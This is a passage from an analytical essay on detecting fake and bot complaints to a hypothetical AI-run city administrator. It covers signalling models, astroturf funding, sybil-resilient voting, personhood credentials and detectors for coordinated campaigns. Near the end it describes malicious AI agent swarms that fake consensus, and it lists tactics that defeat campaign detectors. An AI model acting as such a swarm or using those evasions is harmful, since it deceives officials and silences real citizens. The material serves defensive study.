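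The drop comes from both the extra noise and the way riders and the administrator respond to each other. If riders behaved at noise 0.33 as they do at 0.25, informativeness would still be 0.72. But the administrator would then demand a turnout further above what a harmful closure usually produces. Extra complaints would be less likely to matter, so fewer riders would act on their experience, and informativeness would fall to 0.54. The administrator would then demand an even higher turnout, and further rounds would lower informativeness to 0.49, then 0.46, and eventually zero. At noise 0.32, the same process stops with informativeness at 0.50.

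Complaints would continue after the collapse. Riders who suffer from the closure but find complaining a nuisance would stop, but half the riders in this example enjoy complaining and would do so whether or not the closure hurt anyone. The administrator would receive about 5,000 real complaints in either case, plus the activists', and could learn nothing from the total.

A lower threshold for action can prevent the collapse. If the administrator needed only a 50% probability of harm to act, informativeness at noise 0.33 would be 0.63 instead of zero. Ekmekci and Lauermann call the distance between the starting belief and the threshold the burden of proof. When it is large, people expect their participation to be wasted, so an administrator that requires strong evidence may get none.

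### Why unpredictable fakes do the damage

Fake complaints make protest less informative when their number varies in ways the administrator can't predict. Their average number isn't in the equation. If 3,000 fake complaints arrive after every closure, the administrator can raise its threshold by 3,000 and everything else stays the same. Even 50,000 would do no harm if the administrator knew the exact number. In the earlier table, a campaign that was certain to happen did make the complaints worthless, but only because the administrator learned nothing more than that the total had passed 5,000.

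It is therefore more useful for a designer to know how much the number of fakes varies from one closure to the next than to know that fakes average 30% of complaints. The value of better measurement also depends on the initial level of noise. In the example, cutting the noise from 0.33 to 0.32 raises informativeness from zero to 0.50, but a similar cut from a much higher level would leave it at zero.

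### When effort makes protest credible

The burden of taking part in a protest keeps some harmed riders at home, which can make it harder to learn what people want. But Ekmekci and Lauermann show that this burden can also make a protest informative when it otherwise wouldn't be, depending on how much each person knows and how reluctant the policy maker is.

A rider's complaint changes the outcome only when the total is right at the threshold, so she should decide based on what she would believe in that case. In the example, turnout at the threshold leads the administrator to put the chance of harm at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If a rider's own experience suggests that the closure is harmless, and such experience is right 80% of the time, she should divide those odds by four. She would then put the chance of harm at 27% and not complain, even if complaining took no time or effort.

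If her experience is right only 55% of the time, she should barely adjust the odds. She would put the chance of harm at 55%. Citizens want the route reopened when that chance is above 50%, so she would complain despite her experience. Every other rider would reason the same way, so if complaining had no downside, everyone would complain after every closure and the administrator would learn nothing from the complaints.

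When complaining takes effort, some riders will do it only if they have had a bad experience, which still gives them more reason to complain. Their choices make turnout informative again if the noise is small enough.

So making protest effortless can make it more informative. In the 80% example, nearly all riders would then act on their experience, and informativeness at noise 0.25 could approach 2.4. With these thresholds, removing the effort makes protest less informative only when individual experience is less than 60% accurate. That may well be the case for a rider who knows how the closure affects her but has little idea whether it causes serious hardship across the city. For riders like her, a chatbot that writes complaints in seconds could make complaining less informative even if every complaint is real.

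Strong feelings can make a protest uninformative, just as caring too little can. If people care so much about the outcome that the burden of protesting hardly matters to them, they will protest whatever their own experience suggests.

The model assumes that the burden of protesting is unrelated to who suffers. Fees and in-person appointments violate that assumption because they discourage poorer riders most. The result therefore supports continuing to require some effort to protest, but not barriers of that kind.

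Comparing complaints with messages from people who like the closure may not help an administrator detect false complaints. Ekmekci and Lauermann found that rival protests often can't both survive. If one side's turnout is noisier, the policy maker reacts to it less, so fewer people join, and the policy maker reacts less still. When nobody enjoys protesting, only one side's protest is informative, except by coincidence. A lack of messages from residents who prefer the savings is therefore weak evidence that no such residents exist.

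### Paying a sincere group in secret

A protester's effort is credible only if the protester pays for it. *Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models a firm that secretly pays instead. An official must decide how strictly to regulate a project whose harm is either low or high. The firm wants lax rules in both cases, so the official learns nothing from the firm's own lobbying. An outside group that cares about the project's actual effects can be more convincing.

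For example, suppose the harm is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the official wants the strictness of the rules to equal the harm. The group favors the firm and wants rules one unit laxer than the official does. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rules and the rules it wants.

If the official believes the group, lobbying is worth 3 to the group when the harm is low but only 1 when it is high. If lobbying costs 1.5, the group lobbies only when the harm is low, so the official can rely on its lobbying despite its bias. But when the harm is high, the firm needs to pay the group only 0.5 to make lobbying worthwhile. The group is still sincere, but its lobbying no longer shows that the harm is low.

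An official who expects such payments will choose rules of medium strictness whenever the group lobbies. When the harm is high, the group then gets weaker rules than the facts justify, just as honest riders lost credibility because of the shopping-center owner. The firm also loses the lax rules it would have received when the harm was low, but it may still benefit overall by avoiding the strictest ones.

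### Manipulators who choose their moment

Ekmekci and Lauermann's activists turn up at random, but Lyon and Maxwell's firm pays for lobbying only when the facts are against it, because a sympathetic group will lobby for free when the facts are favorable.

With this kind of timing, an administrator can't simply subtract a predictable number of fakes. Suppose the owner sends 2,390 fake complaints after every harmless closure and none after a harmful one, which is exactly the difference in turnout between the two in the example with noise of 0.25. If riders went on behaving as before, the expected total would be about 6,860 either way, and the administrator would learn nothing from it. Even if it knew the owner's strategy perfectly, it would not know how many complaints to subtract, because that depends on whether the closure was harmful, which is what it is trying to find out. At the 49 cents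 per fake comment that the broadband industry's campaign paid, the fakes would cost the owner less than $1,200.

The owner can do this only if he knows whether the closure is harmful. If he doesn't, he must send fakes after both harmful and harmless closures or after neither, and the administrator can subtract a constant number from the turnout. So fakes do the most damage when they are hard to predict or when the organizer knows more about the harm than the administrator does.

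The assumption that the number of fake participants follows a bell curve is also doubtful. Often there is no fake campaign, but occasionally there is an enormous one, as with the 90,835 bot responses in Britain. Ekmekci and Lauermann's results extend to other patterns of noise if a larger turnout is always stronger evidence of harm, which may not be true when fake campaigns are rare but huge. A turnout of 7,000 could be more convincing than one of 40,000, which would probably mean that someone had run a script. An administrator with a single threshold would be most confident about the largest turnouts, even when their size should make it suspicious.

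### Why disclosure helps but is not enough

Officials could audit groups for secret payments. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an audit always finds the payment, and the official then imposes the strict rules. But to deter payments in the numerical example, the official has to audit at least half of all lobbying if avoiding the strict rules is worth 2 to the firm, and three-quarters if it is worth 5. The model includes no fines. Adding a fine of 5 would reduce the three-quarters to about 41%.

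Lyon and Maxwell proved that the official would do better if the law required firms to disclose these payments. Without disclosure, the official either pays for enough audits to deter the payments or accepts being misled some of the time. Disclosure lets the official ignore the group when a firm has paid it and otherwise believe it. The proof assumes that firms obey the law. Early drafts of the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 required firms to report spending on artificial grassroots campaigns, but Congress removed those provisions before passing it.

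A firm can reduce what an official learns from lobbying even when it discloses its payments. In a strategy Lyon and Maxwell call the "bear hug", the firm publicly pays a group either to always lobby or to never lobby, before anyone knows how harmful a project is. The shopping-center owner might openly fund a taxpayers' group that usually objects to wasteful bus routes, on condition that it never comments on them. The administrator would know about the deal but could no longer treat the group's silence as a sign that a route was worthwhile.

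These deals are fragile because the parties may want to cancel them once they learn the facts. In the model, if a deal pays a sympathetic group to lobby regardless of the harm, the parties cancel it whenever the harm is low, because both would then rather have the official believe the group. Deals with opponents are more likely to last.

A firm can also reduce the worst harm its project might do by just enough that the group no longer finds lobbying worthwhile. The official still learns less than before, but the public faces a smaller worst-case harm, and the official does better than under a bear hug.

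### Corporate grants and nonprofit comments

The best evidence that money affects who speaks up comes from US rulemaking. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied whether nonprofits comment differently after a company gives them money. They matched comments that organizations submitted to federal agencies between 2003 and 2016 with tax records of grants from large companies' charitable foundations.

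They found that a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company in the year it received a grant from that company's foundation or the year after. This estimate compares the same company and nonprofit at different times, so a long-standing shared interest can't explain the increase. In the strictest comparison, which also accounts for years when either was unusually active, the increase was 46%, and grants made after the comments showed no such link. These increases are from a very low starting rate, since only 0.175% of all possible pairs commented on the same rule in a given year.

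The nonprofits' comments also became slightly more like the company's after a grant. When Bertrand and colleagues compared the same nonprofit and company over time, similarity rose by 6.1% of a standard deviation, which was only weakly significant. They also found that when a recent grantee had commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment. Closer wording might mean that the company got more attention from the agency, not a better result.

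Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may be selling their comments, or, when a rule comes up, companies may be giving money to groups that already agree with them. The second is more innocent, but it can still mislead an agency that doesn't know about the money. The agency may take the comment as a sign of how much the nonprofit cares, when the nonprofit could afford to comment only because of the grant. This is close to Lyon and Maxwell's mechanism, although the data don't show whether companies gave more when the facts were against them.

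In some individual cases the influence looks more direct. Bertrand and colleagues describe a Cleveland church whose members had marched against an electricity company's plan. In 2016, the year the company's foundation gave the church $100,000, its leader was the first to sign a letter supporting the plan. They also cite a New York Times report that the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organization, took comments word for word from the lobbying materials of a utility that had given it $225,000.

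For every five comments from companies on rules with large effects, agencies received three from nonprofits with a financial link to a company commenting on the same rule. About half of those links involved recent grants. The pattern was stronger for rules that drew many comments, as we would expect if companies spend money where it matters most.

An administrator shouldn't dismiss every group that has accepted corporate money, though. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which suggests that most grants have nothing to do with influence. The administrator would do better to use disclosures to check whether groups without financial ties report the same harm. Even that would miss money that companies give directly rather than through a foundation, because the public can't trace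 those gifts.

### A laboratory test

People may not reason as carefully as these models assume. *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) tested a related model with students in a laboratory and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

The computer secretly picked a gold jar or a silver jar. The gold jar held 60 gold balls and 40 silver ones, and the silver jar held the reverse. Each "citizen" saw the color of one ball and could send a free message urging the policy maker not to choose silver. The policy maker saw only the number of messages and then guessed the jar.

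The payoffs determined how much the two sides disagreed. With low conflict, policy makers should have chosen gold if they thought it was at least 52% likely, while citizens wanted gold chosen if it was at least 45% likely. With high conflict, the thresholds were 77% and 13%. In theory, messages in the high-conflict game would carry no information, because citizens would want to protest whatever they saw.

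Conflict made protest less informative. Citizens who saw a silver ball, which was evidence against protesting, still protested 35–40% of the time under high conflict, compared with 12–15% under low conflict. Policy makers also responded less to the messages. But the messages always carried some information, although the theory predicted that they would become worthless. Citizens who saw a gold ball were still much more likely to protest, at 82–89%.

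People in this experiment were more honest than the model predicted, so an AI administrator that assumed perfectly strategic citizens would have ignored useful evidence. The experiment is less relevant to Ekmekci and Lauermann's collapse, because it included no fake participants and placed no burden on taking part. Honesty might make the collapse less severe, but nobody has shown that people would stay honest after years of having real complaints dismissed as fake.

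Battaglini and colleagues also let some citizens see the balls drawn by the other members of their group before deciding whether to protest. These citizens' protests matched the group's combined evidence more closely. On Mechanical Turk, policy makers made significantly better choices when groups of five shared information, but the improvement in the laboratory was too small to be conclusive. Riders who compare experiences before they complain may therefore give an administrator better evidence than riders who act alone, even though their complaints will look more coordinated.

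## Counting people instead of messages

In the largest known cases, one actor sent messages that appeared to come from thousands or millions of people. If the FCC had been able to count each person once, the college student who filed 7.7 million comments on net neutrality would have added one to the total. The same method would count a bus rider once, even if the rider was angry enough to complain twelve times.

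The shopping-center owner could still inflate such a count, but he would need 5,000 people willing to help. Because he would have to recruit every additional person, enormous campaigns would become much rarer. The number of fakes would vary less, and in Ekmekci and Lauermann's model this would make honest complaints more informative even if small campaigns continued.

Checking identities costs money and puts off some honest people. A designer might therefore hope for a counting rule that works without it.

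### Rules that make extra votes useless

Suppose residents vote online on whether to reopen the bus route, and anyone can vote as often as they like. Under majority rule, a person on the losing side can win by voting enough times. Researchers call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by voting more than once.

Very few voting rules ensure that nobody gains by casting a second, identical vote or by staying at home. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) gives a short proof of why. Suppose a rule meets both conditions, and add a copy of one person's vote. The copy can't improve the result for her, or she would have a reason to vote twice. It can't make the result worse for her, or a second person with the same views would do better to stay at home. So the result doesn't change, and 5,000 identical votes have the same effect as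 one.

A rule like this can respond to which opinions exist but not to how many people hold them. If it must also treat the options alike, it has to choose at random once each option has a supporter. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) works out which random rules remain. With two options, the best of these rules picks the unanimous choice if there is one and otherwise flips a coin. If 100 people want the route open and one wants it closed, the chance of reopening is 50%, as *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) points out.

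An administrator could avoid a coin flip by favoring the current policy, but it would then have to either reopen the route whenever one person asks or refuse whenever one person objects, and neither rule is very useful in a city.

The results improve if extra votes cost something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each person vote once for free and pay c for every further vote, where winning is worth 1. Their best rule chooses the leading option with probability

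1/2 + c × (margin of votes)

up to a maximum of 1, or with certainty if the vote is unanimous. If c is 0.15, a vote of three to one gives the leader an 80% chance. One more vote would add 15 percentage points, which is worth exactly what it costs, so nobody gains by buying it. Larger electorates usually produce larger margins, and Wagman and Conitzer proved that the probability of choosing the majority's favorite approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

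That convergence helps little against someone with a lot at stake. Reopening is worth $200,000 to the owner, and a fake costs 49 cents at the broadband industry's price, so c is about 0.0000025. If 9,000 residents voted to reopen the route and 1,000 voted against, the rule would reopen it with a probability of only 52%. Reopening would be certain only with a margin of about 204,000 votes.

Organized protest groups routinely share costs, and groups that share the cost of extra votes make the problem worse. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that resists such groups. In very large electorates, it still picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time when c is 0.1 and between one-third and two-thirds of people prefer each option.

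The administrator has to check some identities, but may not have to check everyone's. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes testing whether selected groups of votes came from different people and discarding some if they didn't. The aim is to check just enough that nobody gains from using a second identity.

### Safety and liveness

Identity checks miss some fakes. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, ask what a vote can still achieve when a known share of the voters is fake. They judge a voting rule by who can change the status quo, the policy that stays in force if the administrator does not act. A rule has safety if fakes cannot change the status quo against the will of the real participants, and liveness if the real participants can change it against the will of the fakes. They require both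 because a rule that never changed anything would still be safe.

Take a yes-or-no vote on a change, and let s be the fake share of all votes. Real people cast the remaining 1 − s. The worst case for safety is that every fake votes for the change. It should still pass only if more than half of the real people want it, and half of the real people cast (1 − s)/2 of the votes. Adding the fakes gives the bar that the change must clear:

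s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

With any lower bar, the fakes and slightly less than half of the real voters could force the change through together.

The worst case for liveness is that every fake votes against the change. Even if all the real people want it, it gets only 1 − s of the votes. That clears the bar only if

1 − s > (1 + s)/2, or s < 1/3

| Fake share of votes | Share of all votes the change must exceed | Share of real people it must exceed if every fake opposes it |
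|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 100%, which is impossible |

Fake votes raise the threshold needed to ensure that a change has the support of most real voters. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 votes are fake and the threshold is set at more than 6,000. If all the fake votes support the change, it still needs more than 4,000 of the 8,000 real votes, which is a majority. If they all oppose it, it needs more than 6,000 real votes, or 75%. Once a third of the votes are fake, the threshold is more than two thirds of all votes. Real voters can't reach that alone, so whoever controls the fake votes can veto any change.

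A campaign can go far beyond this limit. In the British vaping consultation, which was not a vote, bots sent 76% of the responses. Real people sent only 24%, so they could not have reached the safe bar of 88% of all responses, or even a simple majority. No adjustment of the bar would have helped, so the department had to remove bots.

The department didn't have to remove every bot. With 27,921 real responses, catching about 85% of the bots would leave fewer than 13,961 and bring the fake share below a third. Real respondents could then force a change only if they were almost unanimous. About 79.6% of them supported restrictions on disposable vapes, and the department would have had to catch about 91% of the bots for that majority to clear the safe bar against the rest.

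These calculations treat s as known. Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating it by examining a random sample of voters, for instance through their Facebook profiles. AI can now produce convincing profiles, so contacting people directly, as the staff in Los Angeles did, is a better test. Suppose an administrator examines 100 random votes and finds 20 fakes. The 95% confidence interval for the fake share runs from about 13% to 29%. To guard against a share of 29%, the administrator must require about 64.5% of votes to approve a change, instead of 60%. If the true share is 20% and every fake opposes the change, the change then needs support from 81% of real people instead of 75%.

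A similar method works when the question is how much to change a policy. Suppose the route has four buses a day, and 45 people want to keep four, 35 want eight and 20 fakes ask for thirty. The median request is eight. The rule that Shahaf and colleagues propose removes the most extreme requests for change, in proportion to the fake share, and takes the median again. With the top 20 gone, the median is four, which is what the real participants would have chosen. The fakes also gain nothing by asking for thirty buses instead of nine.

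### When fakes defend the status quo

The British bots opposed new restrictions, and the Los Angeles emails opposed new fees. Fake opposition to a new rule defends the status quo, so it reduces liveness, and raising the bar for approval makes the problem worse. If 20% of votes are fake and all oppose a change, a simple majority requires support from 62.5% of real people. The safe bar of 60% raises that to 75%. An administrator that responds to fakes by demanding more support may help their sender block the change.

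If the administrator knew that every fake opposed the change, it could lower the bar to (1 − s)/2, or 40% of all votes in this example, and a bare majority of real people would again decide. But if the fakes switched sides, a quarter of the real voters could pass a change. Removing fakes is better than moving the bar because it improves both safety and liveness.

The effect of a fake campaign also depends on when the administrator asks for opinions. If the city has already closed the bus route, the owner is using fake complaints to seek a change, so a high bar for change makes it harder for him to succeed. If the city asks before closing the route, he is defending the status quo, and the same bar helps him.

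This gives an AI administrator an advantage it shouldn't have, because it could make its own decision the protected option by acting first and consulting afterwards. One remedy would be to treat the previous policy as the status quo for the first few months after any change the AI makes.

The status quo may not deserve protection. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that voters should always be able to choose it, because otherwise whoever writes the ballot can abolish it without a vote. That is a good reason to put it on the ballot, but making it harder to defeat needs a further reason, such as the belief that fakes would do more damage by forcing a change through than by blocking a good one. This may be true of a rushed reform, but it's much less plausible if the closed route is keeping people from their doctors.

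### People who stay silent

Shahaf and colleagues assume that every real person votes. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, drop that assumption. Of all identities, voting or not, let σ be the share that are fake and μ the share that are real people who abstain.

In the worst case for safety, all the abstainers prefer the status quo. A change then needs the active support of more than half of all real people, and the bar must also allow for fakes, so it is (1 + σ)/2 of everyone. Only 1 − σ − μ are real people who vote. For them to be able to clear the bar,

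1 − σ − μ > (1 + σ)/2, or 3σ + 2μ < 1

If fakes make up 10% of the total, fewer than 35% can abstain. Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule can do better.

If the people who vote are a random sample of the real population, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1. With 10% fakes, up to 70% can then abstain. This is the original one-third limit applied to the votes cast, because random abstention matters only by making the fakes a larger share of those votes.

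Real turnout can be far below either limit. Meir and colleagues cite a vote on public spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. That is roughly 4,800 votes, so 2,400 fakes would have been enough for a veto even if the participants were a random sample. If they were not a random sample, no rule could have guaranteed both safety and liveness, even with no fakes.

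People who protest are not a random sample, since riders who lost their bus are more likely to complain than residents who never noticed. An administrator that counts complaints therefore can't use the more generous limit, and it nearly always fails the strict one.

If all the abstainers delegated their votes to someone who shared their view, everybody would count again and the limit would return to one-third. Meir and colleagues admit that this may be unrealistic. People who ignore a consultation may not bother to appoint a delegate either.

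Safety also means protecting the will of the majority, which may be the wrong goal. If 10,000 people in a city of a million depend on the route, a citywide vote could keep it closed even if every voter were real. The one-third limit describes how many fakes a majority decision can withstand, so an administrator trying to find out whether a minority is suffering needs other evidence too.

### Proving that someone is a person

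To keep fakes below a third, the administrator needs a way to tell people apart, ideally without learning who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else.

A bus rider might show her passport at a library, where the organization that issues the credentials checks that it hasn't already given her one, then puts one on her phone. When she complains about the bus, her phone sends the city a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that she holds a valid credential that nobody has yet used for this purpose. The city knows her only by a pseudonym specific to its website. If she complains again, the city sees the same pseudonym and still counts her once.

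Neither the city nor the library can trace the pseudonym back to her through the credential, even if they share their records. The design relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break strong cryptography.

The credential doesn't show that she lives in the city. She would have to combine it with a proof of residence, or people anywhere in the world could join the count.

Adler and colleagues would allow several competing issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, so that no single organization controls who can take part. But a person with credentials from several issuers could then be counted several times in a protest. Suppose the city accepts three issuers, and a quarter of participants use credentials from all three. Every four people then cast six votes, and the two extra votes are a third of the total, which is enough to lose liveness. A city that relies on one issuer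 avoids this problem but gives that issuer power over who counts as a member of the public.

Governments and companies have begun to offer such systems. Adler and colleagues point to the Person Credential in British Columbia and to the European Union's work on digital identity wallets. An issuer can also use a person's body instead of documents. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper with the same title, describes the iris pattern as a marker of uniqueness. World, a company whose Orb device scans irises, takes this approach. In October 2026 it made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), but users still need to visit an Orb to prove they are human. The number of downloads is therefore a poor measure of how many people could use the proof in a consultation.

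World is aiming its products at other markets. McConvey (2026) reported in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* that in September 2026 World released free software for zero-knowledge proofs on phones, with age checks as one of the main uses. The following month it launched tools for banks and for checking AI agents, according to Singal (2026) in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. Success in banking wouldn't show that the same tools can protect a consultation. Bank customers have a strong reason not to lend anyone their credentials, because they could lose their money, while a resident who doesn't care about the bus loses nothing by lending hers.

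### Dissidents, exclusion and rented credentials

Anonymity protects people who criticize the powerful, and an administrator that makes policy is powerful. Adler and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court's description of anonymous speech as "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent." They respond to the fear of exposure by saying that the credential itself can't link a protester's words to her name. This is an advantage over asking for a passport or a phone number with every complaint.

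But it covers only the credential. A government may still identify her through her internet address, her browser or what she writes. If she mentions that she takes the 7:10 bus to dialysis on Tuesdays, she has nearly identified herself. Because the city sees the same pseudonym each time she writes, one revealing complaint could expose all the others. The city could reduce that risk by giving her a new pseudonym for each consultation, which would still prevent her from being counted twice in the same consultation.

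Adler and colleagues also acknowledge that people may stay silent if they merely believe someone could trace them. They warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics, and officials could then dismiss those critics' complaints as the work of bots. Cryptography can't prevent this. At a minimum, neither the AI administrator nor the department whose policy people are protesting should decide who gets a credential.

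Other people would not get a credential because they lack papers, live far from an issuer or struggle with the technology. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document. They say issuers can offer several ways to qualify and services can make the credential optional. They also say credentials could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions.

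Optional credentials don't fully solve the problem for an administrator that counts protest. If it counts only people with credentials, the poorer riders who most need the bus may be missing from the total. If it counts people without credentials equally, the owner can send fake complaints without credentials, as before. It could instead count only credential holders but read the other complaints for facts to check. People without credentials could then provide evidence but wouldn't add to the total, so issuing credentials widely still matters.

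A real person can also rent out a credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever services let people use a credential without limit, just as bot operators now pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs. They propose limiting how often a holder can use a credential with each service, setting expiry dates, and regularly checking that the original holder still has it.

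With a limit of one complaint per person, the owner must find a new credential holder for every complaint. To him, 5,000 complaints are worth up to $100,000, so he can pay up to $20 for each. That is about 40 times what the broadband industry's campaign paid for a fake comment, and many people might accept less than $20 to lend a credential they weren't going to use. Requiring a face scan for each complaint would stop them from selling the credential outright, but the owner could still pay them to look into a camera for five seconds. The credential would therefore work better against organizers with little money, such as the student in the FCC case, than against those with a lot to gain.

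### Real people who are paid or exaggerate

Personhood credentials would stop invented people and make impersonation much harder, but they would not stop real people from taking money for their opinions. All 20,000 Los Angeles emails could have carried valid credentials if the residents named on them had agreed to take part, whatever their reasons. At $5 per comment, the broadband industry's $4.2 million would have bought comments from 840,000 real people, slightly more than the number of unique comments Ryan Singel found.

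Paid participants also undermine the safe bar. Suppose identity checks show that 5% of votes are fake, so the administrator sets the bar at 52.5%. If somebody has secretly paid another 25% of the voters to support a change, he controls 30% of the votes. The change then needs only another 22.5% of all votes, or about a third of the sincere voters. A safe bar would have been 65%, but an identity audit would not have revealed that, because every paid voter is a real person who voted once.

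Counting every person equally removes the incentive to exaggerate suffering. If the rider's complaint adds one to the total however badly she says she suffers, she gains nothing by claiming that she will lose her job. But the administrator would then give a patient who can no longer reach dialysis the same weight as a shopper who has to walk an extra block. If it gives more weight to greater suffering, people again have a reason to exaggerate, and a credential can't show how much the closure has harmed its holder.

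## Telling coordinated fakes from coordinated citizens

A city without identity credentials, or one that still reads complaints from people who lack them, has to look for signs of fakery in the complaints themselves. Its staff would probably start with the easiest checks, on where and when complaints arrived, then look at what they say and which accounts act together. All of these checks can flag careless manipulators, but most also flag citizens who have openly organized.

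### Addresses, timing and answer patterns

Hundreds of complaints a minute from a few internet addresses suggest bots, and so do thousands of identical answers. Both signs helped expose the British vaping bots. But everyone in a library may share an address, and complaints arrive in bursts when a union emails its members. People may also give identical answers because they followed a campaign's guide to the form.

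The shopping-center owner can avoid these checks by varying his addresses, timing and answers. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much such precautions help. They used a language model to write fictional propaganda campaigns for groups of 5 to 20 channels on Telegram, a messaging app. They mixed the campaigns into real messages from up to 195 public channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran.

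Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector looks for | Campaign it catches | Score | How to avoid it | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts close together in time | All channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
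| Identical text | Every channel posts the same text | 1.00 | Reword each post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Similar words | Reworded posts that share unusual names | 0.86–0.93 | Make vaguer claims | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day per channel | 1.00 | Make vaguer claims, once a day | 0.87–0.94 |

### Near-duplicate text

A language model can reword a complaint 5,000 times for almost nothing, so searching for copied text now catches only manipulators who reuse the same wording. Software that compares meanings works better. It turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can match a post with a paraphrase or a translation.

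The method's high scores against quiet campaigns are misleading. When each channel posted once a day in its own style, the ten channels it ranked most suspicious included fewer than one campaign channel on average. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels, an operator would have had to wrongly flag about 32 of the 195 real ones, or 16.6%.

The mistakes also fell unevenly. This detector flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and no Israeli ones. The detector that compared words, tested during the Iran–Israel war, flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. Some groups were small (there were only eight Israeli channels), so the percentages are imprecise. But channels that repeat the same sources look coordinated, and which political side is wrongly flagged more often can depend on the detector.

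Coordinated fakes would probably be harder to detect in a complaints office's inbox than on Telegram, because only a fifth of the Telegram messages were about the two conflicts, while everyone who writes to the city about the closure is writing about the same bus. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested their detectors on a simulated Telegram where one language model wrote every channel's posts. Ordinary channels there resembled one another about 40 times as strongly as real ones, and the meaning-based detector's score fell to about 0.6. They treat this as a flaw in the simulation, but a real inbox could begin to resemble it if most residents start using the same few chatbots to write their complaints.

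### Accounts that act together

An operator can ignore the text and look for accounts that repeatedly do the same things at nearly the same time. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, worked out when this kind of coordination can be detected. For each pair of accounts, they calculate p, the probability that two unconnected accounts would act so close together by chance. The average of −ln p is 1 among unconnected pairs. The signal, μ, is how far the average among coordinated pairs exceeds 1.

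With n accounts in total and k of them coordinated, the fast tests they analyze work when μ is above the smaller of these two values:

√n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

They also derive a lower limit, below which the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least 34%. With 10,000 accounts, the formulas give:

| Coordinated accounts | Signal below which no test is reliable | Signal above which fast tests work |
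|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Large groups are therefore easy to detect even if their members are only slightly synchronized, while a group of 20 is detectable only if its members are strongly synchronized. Across 26 known influence operations, the average signal strength ranged from 0.37 to 3.43, depending on how much synchrony Iannucci and colleagues attributed to chance. The fast tests would miss a group of 20 at any of those strengths.

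Their best method reached a median F1 score of 0.62 on these operations, where 1 would mean finding every member and nobody else. They told it how many accounts to look for, which no operator would know. The known operations may also be unusually easy to detect. The method did best when it assumed that ordinary users' timing has almost no pattern, which suggests that the accounts in these operations weren't trying to imitate that timing.

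Finding a tight cluster of accounts proves very little. Under the assumption that gave the best results, the theory classed ten cases as impossible. The method found a statistically significant cluster in all ten, but none of these clusters matched the real operation better than chance. Comparison with ordinary accounts can also overturn a finding. Iannucci and colleagues cite work by Pantè and colleagues in which apparent coordination between different states' operations lost its statistical support once the analysis included ordinary users.

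This method requires accounts with a history, so it cannot distinguish a rider who complains once from a fake account used once. Giving residents a new pseudonym for each consultation protects dissidents, but it would also erase that history.

### Swarms of AI-run accounts

Groups of AI agents can adapt in ways that a fixed script cannot. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines a malicious swarm as several AI agents that keep partly stable identities, share information, adjust to the response they get and pursue a common goal with some independence. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that such agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus by imitating human social behavior.

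A swarm targeting an AI administrator could spend a year making plausible complaints about potholes before it mentions the bus, then copy whichever complaints got results. TeleTwin's quiet campaigns followed a fixed plan, so they are only a rough guide to such a swarm. In the simulation, ordinary AI-run channels that saw a campaign's posts began repeating its claims in their own words, and the detector then flagged some of those channels as part of the campaign. If people behave the same way, residents whom a swarm persuades could be discredited along with it.

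### AI-text detection

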